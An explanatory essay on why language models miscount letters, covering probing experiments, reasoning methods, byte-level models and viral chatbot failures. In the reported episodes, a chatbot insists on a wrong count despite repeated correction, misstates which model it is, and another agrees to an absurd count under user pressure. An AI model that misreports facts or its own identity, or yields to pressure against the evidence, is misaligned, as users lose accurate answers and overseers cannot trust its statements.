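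A preference for common answers explains some models' errors better than others'. Datta and colleagues suggest that Qwen always answers "1" because a letter typically occurs once in a word in ordinary text. But Llama's evenly spread answers show no such preference, and it isn't obvious why 14 should be the usual answer for ten apples. Ait Hou and colleagues tested the idea on OLMo 2, whose training text is public, by counting how often numbers appear in 50,000 documents. Accuracy was higher for more common numbers overall (a correlation of 0.66), but not for lists of eight or more items (−0.12), where most of the errors occurred. They did not find what in the training text leads the model to give one wrong number rather than another. *RepProbe* (2026) found a similar pattern in models that count repeated actions in video. A probe recovered the count much more accurately than the model reported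 it, and the model's answers favored certain numbers.

### Does the model know the count?

The experiments support a weaker claim than either Garcia's statement that "the model knows the count" or Datta and colleagues' statement that models "frequently compute the correct answer internally".

Information that can be extracted isn't necessarily knowledge. A program with a list of GPT-4o's tokens could use the token number 101830 to look up how many r's are in "strawberry", but the number itself isn't knowledge of the count. A linear probe that works on new words is stronger evidence of knowledge. It can only add up weighted values, so training must have led the model to arrange its internal values so that the count is easy to read for many different words. Yet a probe can't show whether the rest of the model uses the count.

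*RepProbe* argues that the output head must at least be able to read the count, because it is also linear and takes the same values as input as the probe does. An output head with suitable weights could do this, but the real one has to assign scores to well over 100,000 tokens in every kind of text, and training may not have given it the weights that a counting probe would have.

*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) tested whether models use the count that a probe reads. Dai and Fan had six open models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters, count identical symbols separated by commas or similar marks. Probes could read the count from the last token of the prompt. But changing the internal values there along the probe's direction, so that a probe would read a different number, almost never changed the answer. When Dai and Fan copied in all the last-layer values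 from another prompt, the model gave the first token of that prompt's answer, even after they reset the part that the probe reads. So at that position the model was getting its answer from something other than the count the probe had found.

Intervening earlier in the computation gave a different result. Shifting the count at every item in the list, from the middle layers onwards, changed the answer in three of the six models, by 0.2 to 0.5 for each unit of the shift. Random shifts of the same size had little effect. Those three models therefore use a count of this kind, though the effect was partial. The other three models' answers didn't change, so those models either use a count in some other form or don't use one.

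Dai and Fan also addressed the concern that Venkatesh's probes might read length instead of count. In lists that mixed the target symbol with others, they could read the count and the total length along nearly separate directions. Models that answered immediately were right only 10% to 48% of the time on these lists, even for counts they managed easily when all the items were the same.

We say that people know a name they can't recall if they recognise it or come up with it a minute later. Three of the list-counting models passed a similar test, making almost no errors when they listed the items before giving the number. But listing the items also lets a model count them again from scratch, so this result doesn't show that the models recovered a count they already held.

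The evidence is thinner for letters than for lists. It comes from models with no more than 9 billion parameters and from Garcia's test on Qwen3 8B, and nobody has reported changing a readable letter count inside a model to see whether the answer changes too. The models also had to answer immediately. GPT-4o's internal values are not public, so outside researchers can't check whether those values encoded the correct count of three when the model said that "strawberry" has two r's.

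### What the two readings have to give up

A probe can recover letter counts from the same models that get the question wrong, and it does so most easily at the tokens that were supposed to hide the letters. Defenders of the perceptual-limit reading can therefore no longer say that the letters are invisible. They can still blame tokenization indirectly, by arguing that it gives models too little practice with letters to learn to output the count. That may be right, but models miscount the apples and the cats in a similar way, although every item is visible. The tokenizer can't cause those errors, and whatever does could also contribute to the letter errors.

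The models had learned enough about spelling for a probe to find letter counts in words it had never seen, so proponents of the no-understanding reading can't treat a wrong count as simple ignorance. A critic could respond that a program that holds the right number but answers "1" regardless is just the kind of pattern-matcher they meant. That fairly describes Qwen2.5 3B's immediate answers to unfinished sentences, but it fits the larger models less well. Qwen2.5 32B counted lists of random strings with 92% accuracy and lists of common words with 70%. If it had no grasp of counting, changing the list's contents shouldn't have made so much difference.

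## Models that can spell a word and still miscount it

Chatbots answer letter questions much better when they first spell the word and keep a tally. Even GPT-3.5 got the correct count of three r's in "strawberry" this way, despite an error in its tally. Oddly, the errors continued despite this simple remedy. In 2026 Google's search engine reported an r in "enigmatic" and then spelled the word correctly, and ChatGPT's voice mode spelled "seventeen" aloud but still counted three e's instead of four.

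### Spelling before counting

Xu and Ma tried the remedy on four kinds of question about ordinary words: how often a letter occurs, whether the word contains a given string of letters, how long the word is, and how many different letters it has. They compared four ways of making the model reason first with two baselines, one in which it had to reply with only a number and one in which it could answer however it liked. The simplest reasoning method asked for the reasoning before the answer. Another, self-consistency, had the model work through the question several times and took the most common result.

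All four methods greatly improved the scores, and GPT-4o came close to 100%. Self-consistency improved them most reliably. Some models also did considerably better when they could answer freely than when they had to give only a number. Xu and Ma think these models sometimes worked through the question without being told to. Just rewording the question didn't help, even when Claude did it.

Xu and Ma tested several models with extra training in mathematics or programming. These models did no better than the general models they were based on. The programming models solved the tasks when asked for Python code but failed when asked the plain question. So they could produce a procedure that works, but the usual wording of the question didn't lead them to use it.

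Training a model on letter questions did work, but narrowly. Xu and Ma gave Llama 3 worked examples of one task at a time, with the reasoning written out before each answer, and then tested it on the others:

| Extra training on | Count a given letter | Give the word's length | Count the different letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34.6% | 74.6% | 57.8% |
| Counting a given letter | 70.4% | 64.4% | 35.0% |
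| Counting the different letters | 45.0% | 39.4% | 87.2% |

Learning to count how often one letter appears in a word made the model worse at counting how many different letters the word contains, although both tasks depend on the same spelling. The model seems to have learned a routine for one kind of question rather than a general method for using a word's spelling.

### Where reasoning helps and where it doesn't

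Reasoning models write out steps by default, so they should not need to be told to. *TASE* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 30 models on ten kinds of task in English, Chinese and Korean, along with three native speakers of each language. The native speakers averaged 89.2%. The three best models, which all reason before answering, were OpenAI's o3 (65.6%), DeepSeek-R1 (50.2%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (49.9%). GPT-4o scored 24.6%.

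This looks like a large gap between people and machines on letters, but several of the tasks have little to do with spelling. Some examples show how much the gap varies:

| Task | People | o3 | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count how often an item occurs in a text | 89.1% | 96.4% | 94.6% | 63.1% | 45.3% |
| Count the parts of a word or character | 98.2% | 75.5% | 75.0% | 71.3% | 40.5% |
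| Recognise a character drawn as a grid of dots | 95.6% | 27.0% | 18.7% | 9.8% | 4.5% |
| Reorder items so that none keeps a neighbour | 92.7% | 31.6% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 0.3% |

The two reasoning models beat the people at counting occurrences. DeepSeek built V3 and R1 on the same base model and trained R1 to reason at length, which makes them useful to compare. R1 did 31 points better than V3 at counting occurrences but only 4 points better at counting parts. A model can write out the letters of an English word one by one, but writing out a Chinese character again doesn't reveal its components. Extra reasoning steps may therefore help less with Chinese.

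The results by language fit this explanation. In English, o3 averaged 86.7% against 91.5% for people, but it averaged only 69.1% in Chinese and 67.8% in Korean. Zhao and colleagues conclude that every model falls significantly short of people, though o3, a 2025 model, was less than five points behind in English.

Larni and colleagues tested newer open models, some of them both with and without reasoning, and found that reasoning did not always help. Given four examples, Qwen3.6-27B recognised palindromes with 95.2% accuracy without reasoning and 88.6% with it. Gemma 4 31B did about equally well either way on the easier tasks. For English words of six or more tokens, models gave the correct length 46% of the time without reasoning and 75% with it, but the two figures come from different sets of models, so reasoning may not account for the whole difference.

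The models also differed greatly in how well they used their reasoning. One task asked for the edit distance between two strings, the smallest number of single-letter insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, got 89% right after four examples. No other model got more than 43%, including several that were also reasoning. Finding an edit distance requires comparing many ways of lining up two strings, so a model can have all the letters and still need a good procedure.

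Written steps can go wrong, as a transcript in *From Outcome to Representation* (2026) shows. The model first treats "strawberry" as an eight-letter word, then lists nine letters, and eventually writes out all ten with the r's correctly numbered 3, 8 and 9. Nearly all of these steps concern the word's length. When the model returns to the r's, it answers 2 without checking its list.

*Decoder-Hybrid-Decoder Architecture for Efficient Reasoning with Long Generation* (2025) reports a stranger case, in which the user had typed "strawberrry", with an extra r. The model found r's at positions 3, 8, 9 and 10 and correctly counted four. But when it first rewrote the word to check its work, it used the normal spelling and dropped an r. It then raised the possibility that the user had meant "strawberry", stated that "strawberries" has two r's (it has three), and suggested that the answer was perhaps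 three. Three would be right if the user had made a typing error, but the model had already counted the letters it was given. Spelling first only helps if the model goes on to count what it has spelled, and here the familiar word drew it away from its correct count, much as McCoy and colleagues would predict.

### Cranberry, Google and seventeen

In April 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT could count the r's in "strawberry", but a user's screenshot showed it finding only one in "cranberry". A reporter then repeated both tests with GPT-5.5 for TechRadar's *ChatGPT anunció que por fin puede superar la sencilla prueba* (2026). ChatGPT correctly found three r's in "strawberry" but only two in "cranberry", which also has three. When the reporter queried this, it replied that it had miscounted. TechRadar suspected that OpenAI had fixed specific cases rather than the way the model handles such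 questions.

A month later, Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written answers at the top of its search results, told users that "Google" contains two p's. PC Gamer's *'There are two 'P's in the word Google'* describes a test that got the same answer. Asked how many r's are in "enigmatic", AI Overviews said one, then spelled the word correctly, without an r. Shrivastava's *Google AI Overviews draws criticism after failing to spell basic words* reports that the system also found an r in "poop", and that it correctly counted one p in "Trump" but spelled the name "Trpum".

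Accounts of the same question sometimes differ. Shrivastava reports that AI Overviews spelled "journalism" as "journadism", whereas Financial Express' *Why Google's AI cannot spell 'Google'* reports that it spelled the word correctly but claimed it contains two d's. Both may be accurate, since these systems can give different answers to different people. Financial Express also reports that when a user asked about the name "Armaan", the system first said it has two t's, then corrected itself to none.

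These mistakes differ in kind from the one about "strawberry". The models that Fu and colleagues tested in 2024 undercounted repeated letters, but seldom listed a letter that a word doesn't contain. The question "How many p's are in Google?" may have led to the invented p's by suggesting that there are some. People rarely ask about letters that aren't there, so "none" must be an unusual answer in the training text. A model that doesn't check the spelling may therefore fall back on a small number, like the Qwen and Gemma models in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* that mostly answered "1". Nobody outside Google can easily test this explanation.

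Google said that counting within words was a known challenge for language models and that it was working on this issue. In PC Gamer's tests, the answer about "Google" later disappeared in one web browser but not in another, and the reporter guessed that Google might be temporarily switching off AI answers to such questions. That would hide the error without changing what the model can do. Yank-Jacobs (2026), in *Why AI can solve hard math problems but can't count*, reports that in early June ChatGPT also failed to count the n's in the days of the week. There are three, in Monday, Wednesday and Sunday.

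In September, a content creator called Husk asked ChatGPT's voice mode how many e's there are in "seventeen", which has four. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) describes the recording. ChatGPT said three, spelled the word aloud correctly, and then said that those were three e's. Husk objected several times and pointed out that it had just spelled out four. ChatGPT eventually said "Alright", but when Husk asked whether it now agreed, it replied that the number was still three.

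ChatGPT had also told Husk that it was running on GPT-6. An OpenAI employee replied on X that the voice was actually an older model, GPT-Live-1, which can hand a question over to a stronger model but hadn't done so here. OpenAI had described the system in much the same way three days before Husk posted the clip, in *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*. Husk asked why a user's repeated objections wouldn't trigger a handover, and the employee said this was a good point.

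GPT-Live-1 passes a question to another model when it predicts that reasoning or a web search would help, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT's new voice mode will slow down if you tell it to*. It does this while keeping up a conversation, choosing many times per second whether to speak, listen, pause or use a tool, according to HotHardware's *OpenAI's GPT-Live Lets ChatGPT Listen And Talk At The Same Time*. The arrangement depends on the weaker model identifying which questions it is likely to get wrong. Counting the e's in "seventeen" sounds too easy to need a stronger model, and GPT-Live-1 evidently didn't identify it as a question it might get wrong.

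### When "three" is a memorised answer

By 2026 the strawberry question was a poor test because so many people had discussed it. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* argues in an appendix that developers have explicitly trained recent models on it, citing screenshots from 7 January 2026. The screenshots are weak evidence because a model could also have learned the answer from the many web articles that give the correct count when reporting chatbots' mistakes. In either case, the model could answer correctly without counting.

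The same appendices have more direct evidence that success with "strawberry" doesn't carry over. In November 2025, the leading chatbots answered the plain question correctly but got slight variations wrong. Adding an extra r to the word and a confusing parenthesis was enough to make Gemini answer incorrectly, and ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 made mistakes on other variations. These few examples came from a handful of deliberate attempts to find errors, so they don't show how often the models fail, though the errors were apparently not hard to find.

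Another drawback of a famous question is that a model may recognise it. OpenAI's April announcement also said that ChatGPT could now solve a popular puzzle about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. (You have to drive, because the car needs to be there.) In TechRadar's test, GPT-5.5 still recommended walking. Grok's answer explained the catch and described the question as a popular test of whether a person or an AI understands the actual goal. Grok may well have worked the answer out, but a correct answer to a question that a model recognises as a test is weak evidence of how it would handle a new one.

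A new model that says "strawberry" has three r's may have spelled the word and counted, or it may only have learned that "three" goes with this question. The answer is about equally likely in either case, so it is almost no evidence for one over the other.

A single failure has a similar weakness. Even if a chatbot miscounts only two words out of 100, one of its hundreds of millions of users will eventually ask about one of those two. That user is more likely to post a screenshot than someone who asked about "blueberry" and got the right answer. The wrong count for "cranberry" is good evidence that ChatGPT didn't have a reliable method for such questions in April 2026, because any reliable method would have handled it. But it doesn't show whether ChatGPT was failing on most words or on very few.

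An experiment in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* happens to show how misleading one word can be. Its authors, Rabe, Clymo and Dong, trained two small models that differed only in whether they added spelling information to the embeddings. When asked for the number of r's in "strawberry", the ordinary model answered 2 and the modified one answered 3. Judging by this question, one model can count letters and the other can't. The authors then gave both models 5,000 questions, with three examples before each:

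| Task | Ordinary model | With spelling added |
|---|---|---|
| Count a letter | 12.6% | 27.4% |
| Name the letter at a given position | 10.3% | 16.2% |
| Reverse a word | 0% | 0% |

The added spelling helped, but the model that "passed" the strawberry test still got nearly three quarters of the counting questions wrong. When asked to reverse a word, both models typically wrote it forwards. A test of whether a model can count letters needs many words chosen in advance, including misspelled and made-up ones that nobody has discussed online, and some questions about letters that don't appear in the word.

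### Having a method, using it, and knowing when to doubt

People who argue about these errors often conflate three questions: whether a model has a method that works, whether it uses that method when a question requires it, and whether its confidence matches its accuracy.

Most of the models discussed here had a method for counting letters in single English words. GPT-4o was nearly perfect once it had to reason, and the programming models could write code that gave the right count. But the transcripts of faulty reasoning show that a model can have only part of a method, and a model that succeeds on short words may still be unable to find an edit distance.

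Choosing a method was a much bigger weakness. A person who doesn't know how many r's a word has will spell it out unprompted, but the programming models needed the word "Python" in the prompt first. Companies also make part of this choice for the model. HotHardware reports that ChatGPT's voice mode lets users set its reasoning to Instant, Medium or High, so the same question can get more or less work depending on the setting. Google presumably has a strong incentive to keep AI Overviews quick and cheap, because it adds them to so many searches.

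Reporters often remark on how confident the wrong answers sound. Financial Express wrote that Google's system "confidently hallucinated letters", and Tom's Guide's *Google’s AI can’t spell its own name* found it odd that the same system is good at working out what a badly typed search was meant to say. Showing that a model is overconfident requires comparing how sure it sounds with how often it is right, over many questions. One confident mistake isn't enough, because a model that always sounds certain and is right 99 times out of 100 will still sound certain the one time it is wrong.

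Conversations make it easier to judge how a model reacts to a correction, and the reactions in these episodes differ. GPT-5.5 admitted its mistake about "cranberry" as soon as the reporter raised it, and AI Overviews retracted its claim that "Armaan" contains t's without being prompted. GPT-Live-1 never accepted the correction about "seventeen". John Scalzi's chatbot, in the post that Language Log collected, accepted the correction but then returned to the wrong count, and another user got GPT-3.5 to agree to a count of seven r's. Accepting a correction isn't much better than refusing it if the model would agree whatever the letters are.

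Skeptics can make a better argument from this behaviour than from the wrong counts. A person who understands letter counting knows that the answer depends on the letters, and if unsure would spell the word first or at least admit to guessing. Chatbots that can spell the word and can count, yet give a number without checking it, don't seem to treat the answer as depending on the letters. Tokenization doesn't excuse what happened with "seventeen" or "enigmatic", because in both cases the system had produced the letters itself.

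Part of this argument is about self-monitoring, the ability to notice which of one's quick answers need checking. People can understand a task and still fail at this, like the readers who don't notice that they have skipped half of the f's in the "finished files" sentence. If a model gives the wrong count on a fast setting and the right one on a slower setting, the change of setting can't have taught it what counting is. So failing to spell out a word before counting its letters shows that a system is bad at judging how much work a question needs. That is a real fault in something people rely on for answers, but it is different from not understanding the question.

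This reply works well for AI Overviews, which had one chance to answer and no one to question it, but less well for the conversation about "seventeen". A reader who has missed an f will see it when somebody points to it. Husk pointed to the fourth e repeatedly, and GPT-Live-1 had the time and the letters to check, but it didn't compare the letters it had just recited with the number it had given. That is a failure of reasoning, even if a very simple one. OpenAI's explanation doesn't excuse the answer, but it does limit how far the result extends, since the result comes from one conversation with a model that was built for fast talk and didn't call on the stronger models available to it.

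## Does letter skill move with general ability?

Models that handle letters badly also tend to do badly at tasks like mathematics, as we would expect if letter errors revealed weak reasoning. We would also expect a model that gets much better with letters to become a better reasoner, but researchers have raised models' letter scores by dozens of points while their general scores barely moved or fell.

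### Nine models from 2024

Xu and Ma tested their nine models on letter questions and also on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems in words. A rank correlation shows how similar two rankings are. It is 1 if the order is the same, −1 if it is reversed, and near 0 if the rankings have nothing to do with each other. To calculate it, we rank the models on each test, take the difference $d$ between each model's two ranks, and square it:

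| Model | Letter counting | Rank | Mathematics | Rank | $d^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.4% | 1 | 86.3% | 1 | 0 |
| InternLM 2 | 60.8% | 2 | 67.9% | 6 | 16 |
| Yi 1.5 | 46.6% | 3 | 81.8% | 3 | 0 |
| Gemma 1 | 41.2% | 4 | 38.6% | 9 | 25 |
| Phi 3 | 39.0% | 5 | 82.2% | 2 | 9 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 35.4% | 6 | 47.8% | 8 | 4 |
| Llama 3 | 34.6% | 7 | 78.9% | 4 | 9 |
| Qwen 1.5 | 30.6% | 8 | 58.0% | 7 | 1 |
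| DeepSeek V2 | 27.2% | 9 | 70.6% | 5 | 16 |

The squares add up to 80, so for $n=9$ models

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}=1-\frac{6\times 80}{9\times 80}\approx 0.33$$

GPT-4o came first on both tests. If we leave it out, every other model moves up one place in both rankings, the differences stay the same, and the correlation almost disappears:

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\times 80}{8\times 63}\approx 0.05$$

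The correlation between letter counting and mathematics across the nine models is 0.33, but it falls to 0.05 without GPT-4o and rises to 0.50 without Gemma 1. With so few models, a correlation of 0.33 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.8, so the 0.05 does not show that the two skills are unrelated.

Letter counting is also the least suitable of Xu and Ma's four tasks for this comparison. A model could do well at it just by saying "one" a lot, which may be how Gemma 1 came fourth at counting letters although it was last at mathematics, at giving a word's length and at counting its different letters. The same calculation for all four tasks gives a different picture. The last column uses MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects:

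| Letter task | Correlation with mathematics | The same without GPT-4o | Correlation with MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count a given letter | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.48 |
| Say whether a word contains a string | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Give a word's length | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Count the different letters | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

Among these nine models, the ones that were bad at giving the length of a word were mostly also worse at mathematics. Critics can fairly cite this as evidence, although nine models is a small sample whether the correlation is high or low.

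A link between letter skill and general ability isn't surprising, because more text and better training improve most of a model's scores at once. Similarly, taller schoolchildren tend to be better readers because they are older. You could make a rough guess at a child's reading ability from their height, but a reading test would be more accurate. A mathematics test is likewise a better way to find out whether a model can do mathematics than a test of its letter skill. To find out whether letter errors and reasoning errors come from the same weakness, researchers have to change one and see what happens to the other.

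### Converting a model from tokens to bytes

Minixhofer and colleagues did this with Bolmo, which they released in December 2025 and described in the journal *Nature* in October 2026. They started from Olmo 3 7B, an open model with seven billion parameters that reads tokens, and converted it to read bytes. The conversion needs less than one percent of the usual training for such a model, according to LMU Munich's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), because most of the network stays as it was. Bolmo processes text in five steps:

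1. It looks up an embedding for each byte. To this it adds Olmo's old embedding for the longest token that ends at that byte, which preserves some of what Olmo had learned about tokens.
2. A small network, the encoder, combines each byte's values with information from the bytes before it.
3. A boundary predictor groups the bytes into patches, cutting where Olmo's tokenizer would have cut. It looks one byte ahead, since after "flower" it can't otherwise know whether the word is over or continues as "flowers".
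4. Olmo's original network processes the patches, one list of values for each, just as it used to process tokens.
5. A second small network, the decoder, combines the results with the values of the individual bytes and predicts the next byte.

The main network therefore still works on chunks about the size of tokens. But Bolmo builds each chunk from its letters, and the letters can also influence the output directly in the last step.

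The training had two stages. In the first, Minixhofer and colleagues froze Olmo's network and trained the new parts to imitate the ones they replaced. The encoder had to produce values that Olmo's first four layers would treat like the old token embeddings. The decoder had to give a token's bytes $b_1,\dots,b_k$ the same probability, multiplied together, that Olmo gave the whole token:

$$\prod_{j=1}^{k}P_{\text{Bolmo}}(b_j\mid \text{text so far},\,b_1,\dots,b_{j-1})\approx P_{\text{Olmo}}(\text{token})$$

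The last byte also has to mark the end of the patch. In the second stage, they trained the whole model on 39.3 billion tokens' worth of text so that Olmo's network could learn to use the new information about letters.

### Better with letters, worse at mathematics

About 0.04% of Bolmo's training text consisted of letter exercises, such as spelling words out, reversing them, and deleting or swapping letters. Minixhofer and colleagues generated these exercises with the software behind CUTE, one of their two letter benchmarks, using 150,000 words that don't appear in the test. Bolmo could therefore have improved because it reads bytes or because it was trained on these exercises.

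To separate the two, they gave the original Olmo 3 the same amount of extra training on the same text, while it went on reading tokens:

| Benchmark | Olmo 3 | Olmo 3 after extra training | Bolmo |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUTE (letter tasks in English) | 56.9 | 72.9 | 78.6 |
| EXECUTE (letter tasks in several languages) | 55.1 | 69.2 | 71.6 |
| Mathematics | 55.3 | 49.8 | 48.9 |
| Programming | 39.5 | 37.8 | 40.7 |
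| Multiple choice, science | 66.3 | 66.1 | 65.5 |
| Multiple choice, other subjects | 77.7 | 76.6 | 75.8 |
| Open questions | 72.4 | 71.7 | 70.9 |

Averaged over the two letter benchmarks, the score rose from 56.0 to 71.0 with extra training on tokens, and to 75.1 for Bolmo, which reads bytes. The extra training alone therefore produced nearly four fifths of Bolmo's gain. It also caused most of the loss in mathematics, and Minixhofer and colleagues suspect that the model forgot some of what it had learned because the new text was less varied. Bolmo's small gain in programming came from solving more problems at least once in 16 attempts, while its first attempts were mostly a little worse.

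This comparison measures the effect of all the extra text, not just the exercises. But the exercises are the obvious explanation, and Minixhofer and colleagues observed that byte-level models didn't pick up the skill without them in such a short training. Three byte-level models that other groups had trained from scratch, EvaByte, TFree-Hat and BLT, averaged only 47 to 49 on the two letter benchmarks, less than Olmo 3 scored while reading tokens, though they had probably trained on much less text. Still, the simplest perceptual-limit reading predicts that a byte-level model will make far fewer letter errors than a matched token model, and the difference here was four points.

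The results are also hard to reconcile with the no-understanding reading. Olmo's letter scores rose by 15 points on tokens, while its mathematics score fell by 5.5. If poor reasoning had caused the letter errors, the model should have needed to reason better to make so many fewer of them. The smaller Bolmo 1B shows the same pattern. It scored 60.0 on CUTE, compared with 27.5 for the token model it came from, but averaged 58.2 on the 21 other tests, compared with 59.8.

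Minixhofer and colleagues also tried transferring a skill from Olmo 3 to Bolmo. They calculated how extra training in following instructions had changed Olmo 3's parameters, then made the same changes to Bolmo's main network. Bolmo's score on an instruction-following test rose from 31.1% to 67.4%, about the same as the trained Olmo 3's 66.9%. Olmo 3 had learned the skill while reading tokens and it still worked in Bolmo, so it can't depend much on how a model takes in letters.

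One could object that this was coaching. Drilling children for a vocabulary test raises their scores without making them cleverer, but the scores of children who weren't drilled can still be informative. Bolmo therefore doesn't prove that Olmo's original letter score was uninformative about its reasoning. It does show that Olmo lacked a specific skill that was easy to add. The model hadn't simply memorised English spellings either. All the exercises were in English, yet its score on the multilingual EXECUTE benchmark rose by 14 points even when it was still reading tokens.

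### Training on strings and on letters

Wang and colleagues had already found a similar pattern with three models that kept their tokenizers. They trained each one on 80% of the questions in their large collection of string tasks, and tested it on questions from the other 20%:

| Model | String tasks before | String tasks after | Average change on three general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 40.9% | 79.6% | −0.87 |
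| Mistral 7B | 26.1% | 82.6% | −1.35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.6% | 77.5% | +0.51 |

The gains of 39 to 57 points may not mean that the models got better at reading letters, because they had to answer by writing Python code, and the training examples contained the correct code. The models had also practised all 1,511 tasks with different strings.

The experiment is more useful as evidence of how narrow such training is. All three models learned to write much better programs for handling strings, but their scores on four general programming benchmarks fell slightly, by about a point at most. The benchmarks of general ability tested exam knowledge, common sense and school science, so they don't show whether the models got better or worse at mathematics. Wang and colleagues had mixed general text into the training to protect the models' other abilities. When they left it out, the general scores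 fell slightly more, but by no more than 1.6 points on average.

In Xu and Ma's experiments, training a model in either letter counting or mathematics didn't improve the other skill. They trained Llama 3 to count letters without using Python. Practice at counting a given letter doubled its accuracy on that task, while its mathematics score went from 78.9% to 77.9% and its score on a programming test from 59.1% to 60.4%. Practice at counting the different letters in a word also improved that skill, but it lowered the mathematics score to 72.9%. The specialised mathematics models in their study were no better with letters than the general models they came from.

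### A skill that arrives late

These results don't explain the correlation across models, but Cosma, Rușeți and colleagues (2025) offer part of an explanation in *The Strawberry Problem*. They trained small models from scratch on an artificial language in which every word was a random string of letters encoded as a single token. Its sentences had no grammar or meaning. The models had to learn seven tasks with words and twelve with letters, such as deleting or replacing a given word or letter.

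The models learned the word tasks easily. On the letter tasks they scored close to zero for a long time and then improved abruptly. The bigger the vocabulary and the longer its words, the later this happened. The table shows when it happened for a vocabulary of 8,192 four-letter words. In the last column, the models had a small extra module that let each token look up its own letters:

| Parameters | Tokens only | With the letters supplied |
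|---|---|---|
| 10 million | Not within 750,000 steps | 77,000 steps |
| 45 million | 180,000 steps | 53,000 steps |
| 150 million | 81,000 steps | 20,000 steps |

Cosma and colleagues counted a skill as emerging once accuracy passed 0.5%, so these figures mark the start of the improvement.

They explain the delay by how little a text reveals about spelling. The mutual information between a word's letters $C$ and the surrounding text $X$ is

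$$I(X;C)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(x,c)}{p(x)\,p(c)}\right]$$

One argument is that ordinary text reveals almost nothing about the letters in a word, because people seldom mention them. That is somewhat overstated for real languages, where even knowing that a word is an adverb makes it more likely to contain a y.

To explain why the improvement is so abrupt, they borrow the idea of percolation from physics. Imagine the tokens and the letters as two sets of dots, with the model learning the lines between them one at a time. At first the lines form small separate clusters, but at a certain density most of the clusters suddenly join up. For a vocabulary of $|V|$ words with $K$ letters each, the theory predicts that the number of training steps needed grows as

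$$t\propto\sqrt{|V|\,K}$$

Doubling the vocabulary should therefore delay the improvement by a factor of about 1.41. The delays were close to this when Cosma and colleagues doubled it to 16,384 words. The 45-million-parameter model needed 260,000 steps instead of 180,000 (a factor of 1.44), and the largest model needed 110,000 instead of 81,000 (a factor of 1.36).

During the long delay before they could edit letters, these models could delete or replace words. They lacked information about which letters belong to which token, and supplying the letters shortened the delay considerably. Bigger models learned which letters each token contains much sooner. If real language models behave similarly, those with more parameters or more training will be better at both spelling and mathematics, and the two scores will be correlated even if neither skill helps the other.

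There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on this evidence. The models were tiny compared with any chatbot, and none of the tasks involved counting. When Cosma and colleagues used Wikipedia sentences with the GPT-2 and Llama 2 tokenizers, the basic model didn't learn the letter tasks at all, whereas deployed models do eventually learn to spell.

### Does spelling help with anything else?

*Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* offers some evidence on the other side, reporting that supplying spellings improves a model's general performance. In its modified models, each token's embedding is the average of an ordinary embedding and a second one that the model builds from the token's first 16 bytes. The researchers trained pairs of models, with and without this change, on the same text in the same order. The modified models predicted text slightly better at every size up to about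 800 million parameters, an advantage equivalent to roughly 8% more computing power. In the largest pair, the modified model scored higher on 16 of 19 standard benchmarks.

The individual scores are less impressive than that count. These are some of them:

| Benchmark | Ordinary model | With spelling added |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science questions) | 67.6% | 71.6% |
| ARC, easy set (school science) | 51.7% | 53.9% |
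| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 23.3% | 23.0% |
| KMMLU (similar questions in Korean) | 13.1% | 29.8% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1.4% | 1.2% |

The improvements in science look real, though modest. MMLU and KMMLU offer four answers per question, so guessing would score about 25%. The ordinary model did far worse than that in Korean, which suggests that it had trouble with the format of the questions. The biggest gain in the comparison took the modified model only a little above chance. Both models failed almost completely in mathematics, so we can't tell from this experiment whether knowing spellings improves mathematical reasoning.

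The researchers also ran a control that makes the general improvement harder to credit to spelling. They gave each token the spelling of some other token, chosen at random, and trained the model again. They measured the results by test loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better:

| Version | Test loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 2.912 |
| Correct spellings | 2.897 |
| Correct letters, without their order | 2.899 |
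| First letter only | 2.907 |
| Another token's spelling | 2.901 |

Correct spellings lowered the loss by 0.015, which means that the model typically gave the right next token a probability about 1.5% higher. Wrong spellings lowered it by 0.011, so nearly three quarters of the benefit had to come from something else about the modified embeddings. The researchers call this surprising and don't explain it. Adding the same learned values to every embedding made no difference at this size, so the benefit doesn't come simply from adding something to each one. The researchers report only the loss for the wrong spellings, so we don't know whether the gains in science would have survived.

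The remaining 0.004 may well be a real benefit of knowing how words are spelled, since spelling probably helps at least a little in predicting text that contains rhymes, abbreviations and typing errors. But it is far too small to support the idea that a model's letter errors reveal how well it reasons.

### Theorems and viral clips

In November 2026, the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was proved with AI. It was the most famous of many mathematical results that AI produced that year. People who say that language models can't reason because they can't count letters are usually making a claim about the technology as a whole, which reads and predicts tokens. The systems behind these results almost certainly read tokens too, since byte-level models had not yet become a practical alternative by October 2026, as LMU Munich noted. Reading tokens evidently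 doesn't prevent a model from doing mathematics at the highest level, whatever it does to the model's spelling.

However, the systems in viral clips are usually not the ones that prove theorems. Google's AI Overviews has to answer searches almost instantly, and the voice model that miscounted the e's in "seventeen" was built for quick conversation. Researchers working on open problems use the strongest models they can get and let them reason for a long time. With that much time, such a model would probably also count the r's in "strawberry" correctly, since even OpenAI's o3, from 2025, was better than people at counting how often something occurs in a text. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is therefore not an example of a single system that reasons brilliantly but can't count letters.

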